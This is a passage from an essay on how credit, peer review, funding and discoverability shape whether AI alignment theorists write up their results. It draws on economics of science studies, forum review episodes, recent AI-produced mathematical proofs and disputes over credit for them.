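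A scooped paper in the same journal as the winner is atypical. It probably came out soon after the winner, since otherwise the editors would have been less likely to take it. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two structures came out within about a month of each other, but a difference of about 50% when the gap was eight months. Some of that difference must come from the journals, and slower teams may have been weaker in other ways. Still, readers might favour the winner much more when it was clearly first.

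Structural biologists also depend heavily on journals to learn about new work. Eighty percent of those surveyed said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it. Forum readers can see the date of every post, so they don't need an editor to tell them who was first.

Mathematicians can establish priority without waiting for journals. In April 2013, Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. A journal accepted it within a month. *Credit History* (Gans and Murray, 2013) recounts how other mathematicians then raced to publish even the smallest improvements, and reduced the bound to about 400,000 by June. Journals could hardly have refereed these improvements in a few weeks, so the mathematicians must have expected their colleagues to notice who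 had made each one.

Priority was valuable because many of the colleagues who recognised it had some say over jobs and grants. This is the main difference from a forum. Alignment theorists can recognise each other's priority just as easily, but a university won't reward it if its staff don't read the forum.

Reputation also affects who gets the credit. When two protein laboratories of similar standing raced each other, the winner received about 55% of the pair's citations. A well-known laboratory that scooped an unknown one received 65%, but an unknown laboratory that scooped a well-known one received only 46%. Hill and Stein found little difference between the structures themselves, and suggest that busy readers use reputation as a guide to quality. Forum readers have even less information to judge by than journal readers, so a more famous author may well get the credit for an idea that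 a newcomer posted first.

Hill and Stein are also unsure how the premium would differ in other fields. It might be larger in pure mathematics, where confirming a result is worth less than in an experimental science, and smaller where two people can answer the same question in different ways. Alignment theory has both kinds of work. Two proofs of the same theorem compete directly, but two accounts of what an agent is may both be useful.

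So a forum can probably sustain a modest premium for being first. Its greater weakness is how little credit it offers in total. The runners-up in Hill and Stein's study could still publish in a respectable journal and put the paper on a CV, while forum authors often don't get even that much for coming first.

### What else rewards disclosure

Scientists in industry face a similar problem because their employers could keep everything secret, but many firms let them publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) discusses two explanations. Publishing might be a "ticket of admission" to the academic world that helps a firm learn from academic research and become more productive. Or scientists might like publishing enough to accept lower pay from firms that allow it.

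Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) supports the second explanation. Stern compared the job offers that different firms made to the same young biologists. Firms that allowed publication offered roughly a quarter less. This is strong evidence that scientists value publishing, because they gave up pay for it.

What they valued is less clear. A biologist might enjoy contributing to science and having the respect of colleagues, or might want a better chance of a university job later. Someone who mainly enjoys contributing could get much of the same satisfaction from a forum, but a forum wouldn't help someone who wants the job unless universities began to count forum posts.

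Open-source programmers, who write software that anyone may use and change, also work without journals. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that many of them contribute partly to show what they can do. Their names are attached to their code, so employers can see who wrote it. The incentive is stronger when the people they want to impress can see the work, when more effort makes it noticeably better, and when its quality is good evidence of the programmer's talent.

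Alignment theory meets these conditions less well than software does. An employer who can't judge a programmer's code can at least see whether the program runs and how many people use it. Few people can judge a long proof about agents, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it was hard. For theorists, the right people are a handful of funders and senior researchers. The reward depends almost entirely on them, though it could still be substantial if they read carefully.

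The economists Lei Xu, Tingting Nian and Luís Cabral tested how much career prospects motivate people to contribute to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. After users found a new job, activity that adds to their public reputation, mainly answering questions, fell by 23.7%, while activity that doesn't, such as editing other people's posts, fell by only 7.4%. People in a new job presumably have less time for both, so the difference of about 16 points is a better measure of the career motive than the full 23.7% drop.

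After their job search ended, people still posted more than three quarters as many answers as before. That favours Byrnes's side of the argument, but an answer on Stack Overflow may take ten minutes. People's willingness to do many small, useful jobs for reasons other than their careers doesn't show that they will spend three months on the tedious part of a proof.

Even a reward with no career value can keep people contributing. Jana Gallus ran an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, whose editors mostly use pseudonyms. She chose about 4,000 promising newcomers and gave a random selection of them a purely symbolic award that other users could see. The award increased the share who were still active in the following month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

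An award like this would cost a forum almost nothing and could go specifically to clear write-ups of old results, which tend to earn little karma. However, Gallus measured whether people stayed, and a theorist could stay on the forum for years without ever posting a finished proof.

The best example of people finishing hard theoretical work in the open is the work that followed Zhang's theorem. In June 2013 the Fields medalist Terence Tao turned the search for a smaller bound into a Polymath project, an online collaboration open to anyone, where participants post their conjectures and failed attempts as they go. Gans and Murray write that within about a month the bound had fallen from just under 400,000 to 5,414. The participants also did the laborious last stage and produced a joint paper.

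Several features of this project are hard to copy. Everyone agreed on the goal, and a single number measured the progress from each contribution. A famous mathematician organised the project, and it led to a paper that counted in academic careers. Most questions in agent foundations have no such number, but a forum could use the same method for the few that do, such as improving a known bound or filling a well-defined gap in a proof.

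What alignment theorists say and do fits a mixture of motives. The researchers who developed infra-Bayesianism posted a great deal of difficult mathematics despite weak credit, but their formal paper came years later. Soares put off writing up his tiling result, and the researchers Krueger talked to had not written papers. Each delay or omission came at the stage where the economic theory predicts it. These are only a few authors, though, and limited time would produce much the same pattern as limited credit.

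### When machines supply the proofs

AI now does much of the work that the economic argument assumed people would have to be paid or praised to do. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*, a long mathematical physics paper from November 2026, reports that its human authors used AI models to improve the exposition, search the literature, proofread, and prove seven technical lemmas and propositions, which the authors reviewed one at a time.

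Making papers easier to write should help most where credit is weakest. If AI cut the effort of the write-up in the invented example from 30 to 10, even a theorist who got only 25 in credit would gain 15 by publishing, without anyone having to found a journal or change a grant. A theorist whose ideas are still confused would save less effort, because working out the explanation is part of the research.

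The same technology has made rivals much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth flow of fluid can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on the same question for about a year, using AI. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Buckmaster said that they had key results on related equations by 15 August and a computer-checked proof a week later, and were then trying to turn the AI's arguments into readable papers.

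OpenAI said it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. It had its result four days later, using about 10,000 AI agents at once. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company denied any ties to other research.

Whatever happened in private, the dates show how risky it has become to take time to write carefully. The hypothetical theorist faced a 10% chance that a rival would finish within a month. A rumour can prompt a company with enough computing power to start, and it may then finish in less than a week.

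The obvious defence against losing credit is to publish at once and explain later. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), when Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the proof came out as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code with a short explanatory note. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that at almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript.

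A proof like this meets only half of the economists' definition of disclosure. A computer can check it, but people can't yet use its ideas, because nobody has had time to understand them. Once the proof is out, credit for being first doesn't encourage anyone to explain it.

Researchers also have a new reason to keep drafts private. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's Mastodon account, quoted an author who had discovered that an unfinished draft had been public since January 2025. The author understood that AI models had later used it as source material. If a model can turn a half-finished idea into a theorem before its author does, weak credit is less likely to have its expected effect of making people relaxed about sharing early ideas. Posts on the Alignment Forum are as easy for a model to read as that draft was.

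### Who gets credit for a machine's proof

Sharing an early result benefits a scientist academically if whoever takes the next step cites it. Gans and Murray describe this as one of a scientist's main choices. The scientist can keep going alone and publish everything at the end, bring in collaborators, or publish the first step and wait for citations. Zhang chose the last option, and each improvement by somebody else made his contribution look more important. But if the next step comes from a machine whose owner doesn't trace its sources, the first author may get no credit.

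In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof of a major result in the mathematics behind particle physics, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The proof passed the committee's tests, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

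The committee withheld the material while it checked the proof and whether credit was fairly attributed, and some people criticised the delay. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because a proof can then come out with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that physicists as a whole should set such a policy, and until that happens they will release material immediately and label it as unassessed.

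The five eminent physicists and mathematicians don't name the earlier work in their statement, so it can't by itself repair the omission. But it shows that people with enough standing can insist on proper credit after the fact when the problem is famous. A forum post on agent foundations would probably have no such defenders, and a machine could rediscover or absorb its main idea without anyone noticing.

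Other mathematicians have made similar complaints. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* praises an AI result that broke a long-standing bound, but objects that the result's opening pages don't separate new ideas from those of Henry Cohn and his collaborators. It argues that the real value usually lies in the ideas behind a breakthrough and in other people absorbing them, although mathematicians often treat unsolved problems as their currency.

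OpenAI's policy is to name no human authors for proofs that its systems produce entirely. In a statement quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*, the company says that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. The policy is honest about where the proof came from, but an AI system has no career for credit to advance, so the credit goes to OpenAI, which has its own reasons to want it.

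Priority certainly influences what the companies do. *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against a Caltech event at which participants would use AI to attack open problems. It accuses the companies of an "arms race" to be first to prove famous conjectures, and says mathematicians normally take care not to scoop colleagues who are close to finishing, while the companies don't. Human mathematicians then have to check and explain the results, and get no credit for it. The letter is campaigning, but the Navier–Stokes dispute fits its description in at least one respect, since OpenAI says a rumour about other people's success prompted its effort.

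A problem's fame may matter less as the cost of a proof falls. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. At that scale, a company can try questions that few people have heard of. Somebody still has to state them precisely, which is often the hardest part in agent foundations. The priority rule has always rewarded people more reliably for answers than for good questions or definitions.

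### What young mathematicians expect

The value of credit to people depends on what they can get with it. Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed graduate students and postdocs in mathematics about this change. They received 268 anonymous answers from nearly 60 universities, almost all before OpenAI's October release. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

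The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measured intentions to leave rather than actual departures. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats the result as evidence that the field is dying, which is more than the survey can support.

DeepTech reports that more than half of those who used AI in their research said they didn't like using it, yet over 60% were paying for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If so, credit still strongly motivated these mathematicians, even though they doubted that it would lead to a career.

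News reports also disagree about what a figure of roughly three quarters measures. DeepTech gives it as the share who were losing their drive to do research because AI was moving so fast. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* says that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. These may be answers to two different questions. The difference matters because people who fear for their job prospects might work harder for credit, while people who no longer see the point of proving theorems won't respond to it at all.

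In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT predict that AI will move mathematics away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, towards understanding, judgement and communication. They propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work, because a paper alone no longer shows what its author can do.

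Alignment theorists outside academia already judge each other partly in this way, which favours people they know. A published paper used to help strangers. If AI can produce a decent paper in an hour, academic credit loses some of its value just as alignment theorists are trying to get more of it.

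## How errors are caught and how funders tell good work from bad

Referees can look for mistakes in a proof and judge whether the result matters. Acceptance also serves as certification, a signal to outsiders who can't follow the mathematics that the paper has been checked. Alignment theory needs all three, and different people may be best at each. A logician who has never thought about AI can find a gap in a proof about agents, but only people who know the field can judge whether the theorem would make any AI safer, and they often disagree. Funders and hiring committees who can do neither have to rely on certification.

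Krueger and Manheim want theorists to send more of their work to referees. How much that would help depends on how well referees catch errors and tell good work from bad.

### What experiments show about formal peer review

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two independent committees review about a tenth of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives counts for the 882 papers in the 2021 experiment, which are enough to work out the full pattern of agreement and disagreement.

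| | Other committee accepted | Other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| One committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

If the committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rates, they would have disagreed on about 35% of submissions. The real committees disagreed on fewer, so they did notice something about quality. But each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

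Huang also used the public scores of some 36,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees reviewing the same papers would disagree. They would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the period, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same method gave too low a number when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. Between 38% and 58% of the variation in scores came from differences between papers, and the rest came from who reviewed them.

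These figures measure agreement, and two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong. Planting errors in a paper tests more directly whether reviewers catch them. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published studies that intervened in working review systems. In one, at the medical journal *BMJ*, reviewers received a paper with eight deliberate errors and pointed out about two on average. In another, at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers also missed most of the planted errors, yet only 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out bad work than at ranking good work. Consistent with this, Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

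It is less clear that peer review filters out bad proofs. A poor medical paper tends to have several visible faults, so a reviewer can reject it without finding them all, but a forty-page proof with one false lemma can look excellent. If referees reject a paper because they dislike it, without finding the mistake, its author also learns little.

According to Boudreau, training and checklists hardly affect what reviewers conclude, and paying reviewers mostly brings in more reviews sooner. Reviewers' expertise affects their judgements much more. In one experiment, small random differences in how closely a reviewer's own work matched a proposal changed its score by nearly a point.

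Seb Farquhar, an alignment researcher, wrote in a forum discussion that existing venues have few reviewers who know alignment, so the reviews are poor and complain about things that distract from the main point. He added that authors feel lucky to hear back in four months. Another researcher, who had published several physics papers, could remember only one useful referee comment, which was about a typo in an equation.

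An affiliation with an unfamiliar nonprofit may also put theorists at a disadvantage in peer review. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 papers that psychology journals had already published and sent them back to the same journals under invented names and affiliations. Three journals noticed, and eight of the nine papers that went to review were rejected. Boudreau warns against reading too much into this, because the journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway, and an affiliation such as "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential" would put reviewers off more than an ordinary unknown university. An author whose real employer has a name like that would still be at a disadvantage, although a journal could solve the problem by hiding authors' names.

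AI reviewers would remove much of the noise. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, found that committees of AI models agreed with each other more than human committees did, especially when the models came from the same family. But closely related models may also miss the same error, and their agreement would then make a false theorem look more reliable than it is.

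### What forum readers catch

On the forum, checking takes several forms, and the people who do it get different things out of it.

| Form of review | Who does it | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a post | Anyone interested | Karma and perhaps the author's thanks |
| Comments on a private draft | People the author knows | An acknowledgement, and help with their own drafts later |
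| Formal reviews, tried in 2021 | Three volunteers | A post under their own names |
| LessWrong's annual review | Users who look back at posts a year or more old | Karma and sometimes a prize |

The best evidence on comments comes from a theorem that turned out to be false. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) published it on 21 August in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, and their work on natural abstractions relied on it. Suppose you have two photographs of the same street and a summary of them, such as "it is raining". The summary is redundant if either photograph alone reveals as much about it as both together. Someone who sees only the first photograph then draws a new summary at random from the probabilities it suggests. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that if the old summary was nearly redundant, the new one would be too, with an error at most a fixed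 multiple of the old errors.

They measured the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Its formula is awkward, so they used a simpler one that is accurate when the two distributions are nearly equal. They scaled the distributions down until the differences were tiny, so that the simpler formula would apply. But this shrank most of the probabilities at the same rate as the differences. If scaling turns probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.0004 and 0.0001, one is still four times the other, and the simpler formula is as inaccurate as before.

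One reader, Jeremy Gillen, commented early on that this part of the proof "feels like magic" and that he was suspicious of it. In mid-October he and Alfred Harwood, who were working through the post for a project at the agent foundations group Dovetail, announced that they had found the mistake and a counterexample in which the new error was more than ten times the largest old one. Further examples, in which the ratio grew without limit, ruled out even a weaker version of the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell checked the argument in public and said they were now more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

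The forum handled this well, and in less time than many conferences take to return first reviews. Readers found a subtle error about eight weeks after publication, and the authors acknowledged it and thanked them. On 31 October, Lorell published a proof of a similar result using a different measure of error.

But it was lucky that Gillen and Harwood wanted to improve the bound, which gave them their own reason to go through every step. Such a motive is one way out of the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone hopes someone else will check, but it only works for results that someone wants to build on. For about its first month, the post had 68 points and two comments, one of them a reply from Wentworth. Before October, both sides had also seen numerical signs of trouble and dismissed them. Wentworth and Lorell attributed them to rounding, and Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his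 own code.

Unnoticed errors leave no record, so we can't tell from this case how many others remain. A fair comparison with journals would require planting errors in forum posts, as the *BMJ* did in a paper, and nobody seems to have tried this.

Much of the most careful reading happens before a post appears. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* that he regularly gives authors private feedback. Making it public, he said, would be perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He doubted that anyone except the authors would gain much from it.

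Private feedback can improve a draft a great deal, but it gives readers almost no assurance that the work is sound. They see a list of people the author thanks and can't tell whether any of them checked the proof, or even liked the draft. Farquhar also thought researchers get less criticism this way than they should. Authors don't ask for enough comments from people who think differently, because those comments are uncomfortable to receive and take effort to use.

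### Attempts at formal review on the forum

In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret began writing public reviews of forum posts to learn what peer review for alignment would look like (*Reviews for the Alignment Forum*).

They first reviewed a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about whether a trillion times more computing power would be enough to build transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* praised the argument but objected that it depended on getting that much computing power soon, a premise Kokotajlo never defended. He replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He was arguing that if a trillion times more would very probably be enough, a much smaller increase has a reasonable chance of being enough too. One reviewer admitted misreading a key sentence but thought the post's examples still gave no reason to expect success with less. They argued about probabilities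 at length without reaching agreement.

Three people had read a post carefully, written a long review, and attributed to the author a premise he rejected. Journal referees make such mistakes too, but here everyone could at least see the author's answer. Less reassuringly, someone later nominated the review for LessWrong's annual review while admitting they had not had time to read it thoroughly, and an organiser eventually agreed that it had not described Kokotajlo's argument fairly.

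The second review, by Jérémy Perret, discussed Abram Demski's plan for AI that learns human norms from feedback it can never fully trust. Perret thought language was a poor main example because it has no single correct usage. He also wanted the post to explain why the problem mattered for safety and to leave the technical part for a separate post. These are sensible comments about clarity and relevance, but neither post contained a long proof, so the trial doesn't show whether volunteers would check one.

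One reader warned that the prospect of public review might distress some authors enough to stop them from writing. That would be a serious loss in a field where people already worry that results aren't being written up.

In LessWrong's annual review, users nominate old posts, review them and vote on which have lasting value. When the site's developers considered building a proper alignment review on top of it, Shah was doubtful. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, while he usually finds discussion of the details more useful. He thought academic referees mostly accept that a problem matters if their discipline has long treated it as important, and spend their effort on the details.

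Shah also argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix the confusions he saw in the field. Another commenter objected that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah agreed, but still didn't expect them to catch much. Gillen and Harwood's later discovery supports the commenter. They noticed a step that Wentworth and Lorell had stopped questioning, and they didn't have to be better mathematicians to do so.

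One participant in the discussion suggested that detailed reviews are most useful soon after publication, and broad assessments a couple of years later. If so, the annual review is reasonably timed for judging relevance but too late to stop people from building on a false lemma.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can now check whether a theorem is true better than referees or forum readers can. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the definitions, the assumptions and every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows by permitted rules. Anyone who trusts that program needs to read only the definitions and the final statement, however long the proof.

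Wentworth and Lorell could not have formally proved their August argument, because the proof would have had to show that the simpler formula became accurate as they scaled the distributions down, and it didn't. Formal proofs used to take too much work for most theorists, but AI can now write very long ones, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Testing examples by computer is a much weaker check. After Lorell published the corrected theorem, a reader had an AI model write code to search for counterexamples. The search found none, but the reader admitted to not having read the code. The result is mildly reassuring at best. One counterexample to the August theorem used probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰, which a search through ordinary distributions would almost certainly miss.

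Even a perfect formal proof leaves open whether its definitions mean what the author's prose suggests, and whether its assumptions can be satisfied. Suppose somebody proves that every agent with four properties will let people switch it off. If no agent can have all four at once, the theorem is still true and a proof checker will accept it, but it doesn't apply to any machine that anyone could build.

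The corrected theorem also shows how relevance can remain open. If the old summary has errors *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and *ε*₃, each error of the new one is at most

5(*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + *ε*₃).

A program could confirm the factor of five. But Lorell measured these errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which he said looked somewhat ad hoc compared with the original measure, and he was unsure whether the rest of the theory should adopt it. Deciding whether it should requires a view about what the errors are supposed to measure and why that matters for alignment. As machine checking becomes easier, referees could let computers check correctness and spend their own time on such questions, where they agree least.

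### Why patrons came to rely on reputation

European princes faced the same problem as funders who can't judge theorists. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) traces open science to the way courts chose their scholars in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Before then, people who studied nature often kept their discoveries secret.

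Princes and nobles supported scholars partly for practical services and partly for prestige, since a famous astronomer made a court look splendid. As the new science became more mathematical, patrons found it harder to tell an astronomer of genius from a fraud, and choosing a fraud would make them look foolish. So they relied on a scholar's reputation among people who understood the subject. Scholars had previously had reason to hide their work, but to earn this reputation they had to show each other enough of it for others to judge.

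Rivalry between patrons also helped scholars, because Europe had many courts and a scholar with a high reputation could leave one for another. David (2004) argues in *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions* that this competition won scholars better financial support, more freedom to choose their work, and larger "information rents", the extra rewards people can get because they know things their paymaster can't check. In *Patronage, Reputation and Common Agency Contracting in the Scientific Revolution*, David (2004) argues that these rents drew more people into the new sciences and helped them organise in formal academies, which rival states then paid for.

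This history partly supports the founders of the Alignment Forum. Peer reputation guided money before scientific journals existed, so a field may not need journals to direct its funding. But that system depended on peers with reasonably independent opinions and several patrons willing to act on them. In agent foundations, the experts on a subject may be three people who work together, and a theorist who loses the confidence of one large funder may have few others to turn to. David regards open science as a "fragile cultural legacy" that won't necessarily survive just because scientific methods work.

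### Open Philanthropy's two judgements of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge alignment theorists without relying on reputation alone. It found MIRI's research hard to assess, so it set up an unusually thorough review and described it when announcing the resulting grant.

MIRI chose five of its best recent results, all on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had asked it to give some preference to work by newer staff. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four results that had been written up, with two advisers reading each result. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer, and the group then met for a day to compare impressions.

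They judged technical quality separately from relevance. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Most advisers doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

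A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar shows why it is useful to judge technical quality separately from the importance of the subject. The paper, published at a conference on machine-assisted proof, is about how a proof checker can reason about its own logic. Open Philanthropy had more trouble finding an outside reviewer for it than for any of the other papers, and the reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. But the advisers' doubts about the agenda applied to this paper too, and its technical quality didn't persuade them that the subject was important.

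Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. It gave anything at all partly because its own judgement might be wrong. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. That may be because he understood them better, but people who spend years on a subject also tend to have believed in it from the start.

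MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. It was still surprised by how much weight the funder put on the advisers' reviews, because it had expected the advisers to talk to its researchers before deciding whether the papers mattered. If MIRI was right, reading the papers was a poor test of their relevance. But a group that can persuade people only through long conversations can't persuade a distant funder, which is the problem certification is supposed to solve.

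The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so Dewey and Christiano heard it in person and no outside expert reviewed it. It was public by the following year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years and cited one machine-learning researcher's very positive review of this work as a main reason.

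That comes to $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had refused. The grant page doesn't name the reviewer, but it describes someone interested in AI safety whom at least one close adviser, and the machine-learning community generally, considered outstanding. Like David's patrons, Open Philanthropy dealt with its uncertainty about the work by asking whom other experts respected.

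Open Philanthropy had other reasons besides the review for making the larger grant. By 2017 it had made more grants in the area and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It remained sceptical, on balance, that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more convinced that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

Krueger could fairly point out that the result that brought in the money was the one MIRI had meanwhile made public. Byrnes could answer that one expert's close reading of it mattered, rather than a journal's acceptance. Both would have to admit that a lot depended on that expert, and that if the expert had been busy or liked the work less, MIRI might have waited years for a comparable grant. After MIRI made most of its research private in 2018, outsiders had even less evidence for judging its work.

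### Judging theorists in 2025 and 2026

The sums are now much larger, but no funder seems to have published anything as frank about a theorist's work in 2025 or 2026. Grant announcements give the amounts, the recipients and their plans, but not which experts read the technical work, what those experts disliked, or how close the decision was.

UK AISI's fund had to turn down most of its applicants. Research on other funders suggests that its panels could reliably reject the hopeless applications but would have had much more trouble with those near the cutoff. Boudreau describes a study in which sociologists got about a dozen new reviews of each of 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The foundation had funded half of them. The old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66, far better than chance, but the new ratings would have reversed the decision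 on 25% to 30% of the proposals. The proposals were in economics, physics and chemistry, where reviewers largely agree on what a good question is. Reviewers of alignment theory probably disagree more.

Part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is not yet firm and depends on hiring and computing needs. A funder can observe these easily, but they don't show whether the theory is any good. To judge the theory, Coefficient Giving has to trust the founders' records, earned mostly at institutions such as DeepMind and OpenAI, or ask other experts again later. A new theorist with no such record has to find some other way to be noticed.

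As part of its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of three of MIRI's papers without the reviewers' names, so other donors could see the objections for themselves. The Alignment Journal's paid referees and reviewer abstracts, which are short public assessments of accepted papers, could provide something similar without each funder having to commission its own reviews. Funders would still need to consult different people, because if they all ask the same few experts, a theorist whom those experts misjudge will get the same answer from every funder.

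## Whether results are found, cited and built on

A correct result does little good if the people who could use it never find it. In 2022, an alignment researcher urged other forum authors to put more of their posts on arXiv. Papers there appear in Google Scholar, a search engine that many academics rely on and that counts each paper's citations. Posting on arXiv would also give authors some protection against others claiming their ideas.

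One commenter, who had worked as a consultant summarising published evidence for companies and governments, had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a similar database didn't list. Another thought arXiv was useful for little except status, because anyone searching for an AI safety topic will find the forum first, and a web page is easier to browse than a PDF. They were probably thinking of different readers. An author who wants to reach both groups has to keep two versions, because a post that only links to a long PDF loses about 80% of its readers, by one forum user's estimate.

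### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

The researcher who made the proposal thought submitting a post could take less than an hour if everything went well. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said it usually took under 15 minutes. But these figures cover only the submission. David Manheim gave rough figures for three pieces of work he had helped turn into papers, including the one whose hours Issa Rice logged.

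| Work | Time spent on the original | Time spent on the conversion | Citations when Manheim reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ways in which Goodhart's law operates | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours | 57 |
| Why people work on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing, after much reading and thinking | About 110–150 hours | None found |
| A model of the arguments about risks from advanced AI | 1,000–3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 | None found |

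Rice's own share of the second conversion took 89 hours, more than four times as long as writing the post. The largest project took the least work to convert, partly because its authors left the diagrams as screenshots and did not use LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians and computer scientists usually use. A theorist with one short, good idea therefore has to do the most work relative to the content. The first two figures are also close to the 100 hours assumed in the earlier example of a write-up.

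Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Scott Garrabrant's original forum post distinguished four reasons this happens. A high score may be partly luck, extreme scores may occur only in unusual conditions, raising the score may not cause what it used to indicate, and somebody may manipulate it. Manheim thought the exposure the paper brought was well worth the work. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used the four categories to interpret experiments in which they trained language models too hard against an imperfect measure of human preferences. We can't tell how many of them would have found and cited the post without the paper.

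The two papers without citations were much newer, so comparing them with the first is unfair. Manheim said that the paper on agent foundations got less attention than more technical work, but he still considered it valuable as a reference.

### Two refusals

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, had written a popular post with Tom Lieberum about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, quite suddenly learns the general rule. Nanda had trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and worked out that it did so by turning them into rotations of a circle.

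Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which refused it because it does not accept "blog posts". Nanda then paid someone about $200 to typeset it in LaTeX, and arXiv refused that version without giving a reason. Nanda thought the second decision was fair enough, given how many submissions arXiv must get, but stopped trying for the time being. Commenters mostly blamed the format, because one of arXiv's moderators apparently had a good impression of the analysis. The case contradicts Manheim's earlier guess that arXiv would accept any alignment post with more than about 100 points on LessWrong.

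In January 2023, Nanda, Lieberum and three colleagues, including the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, released a full paper on arXiv, and ICLR accepted it. The paper added ways to measure the network's gradual progress before its sudden improvement, and other researchers have cited it hundreds of times. The refusals may even have led to a better paper. But this success depended on co-authors who knew what a conference expects and a subject that machine-learning reviewers recognised, and a theorist working alone on agents may have neither.

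arXiv refused the PDF of Steven Byrnes's introductory series without explanation. He suspected the reason was its layout, its casual tone and funny pictures, or its mix of disciplines. He posted it instead on OSF, a preprint server that fewer computer scientists browse.

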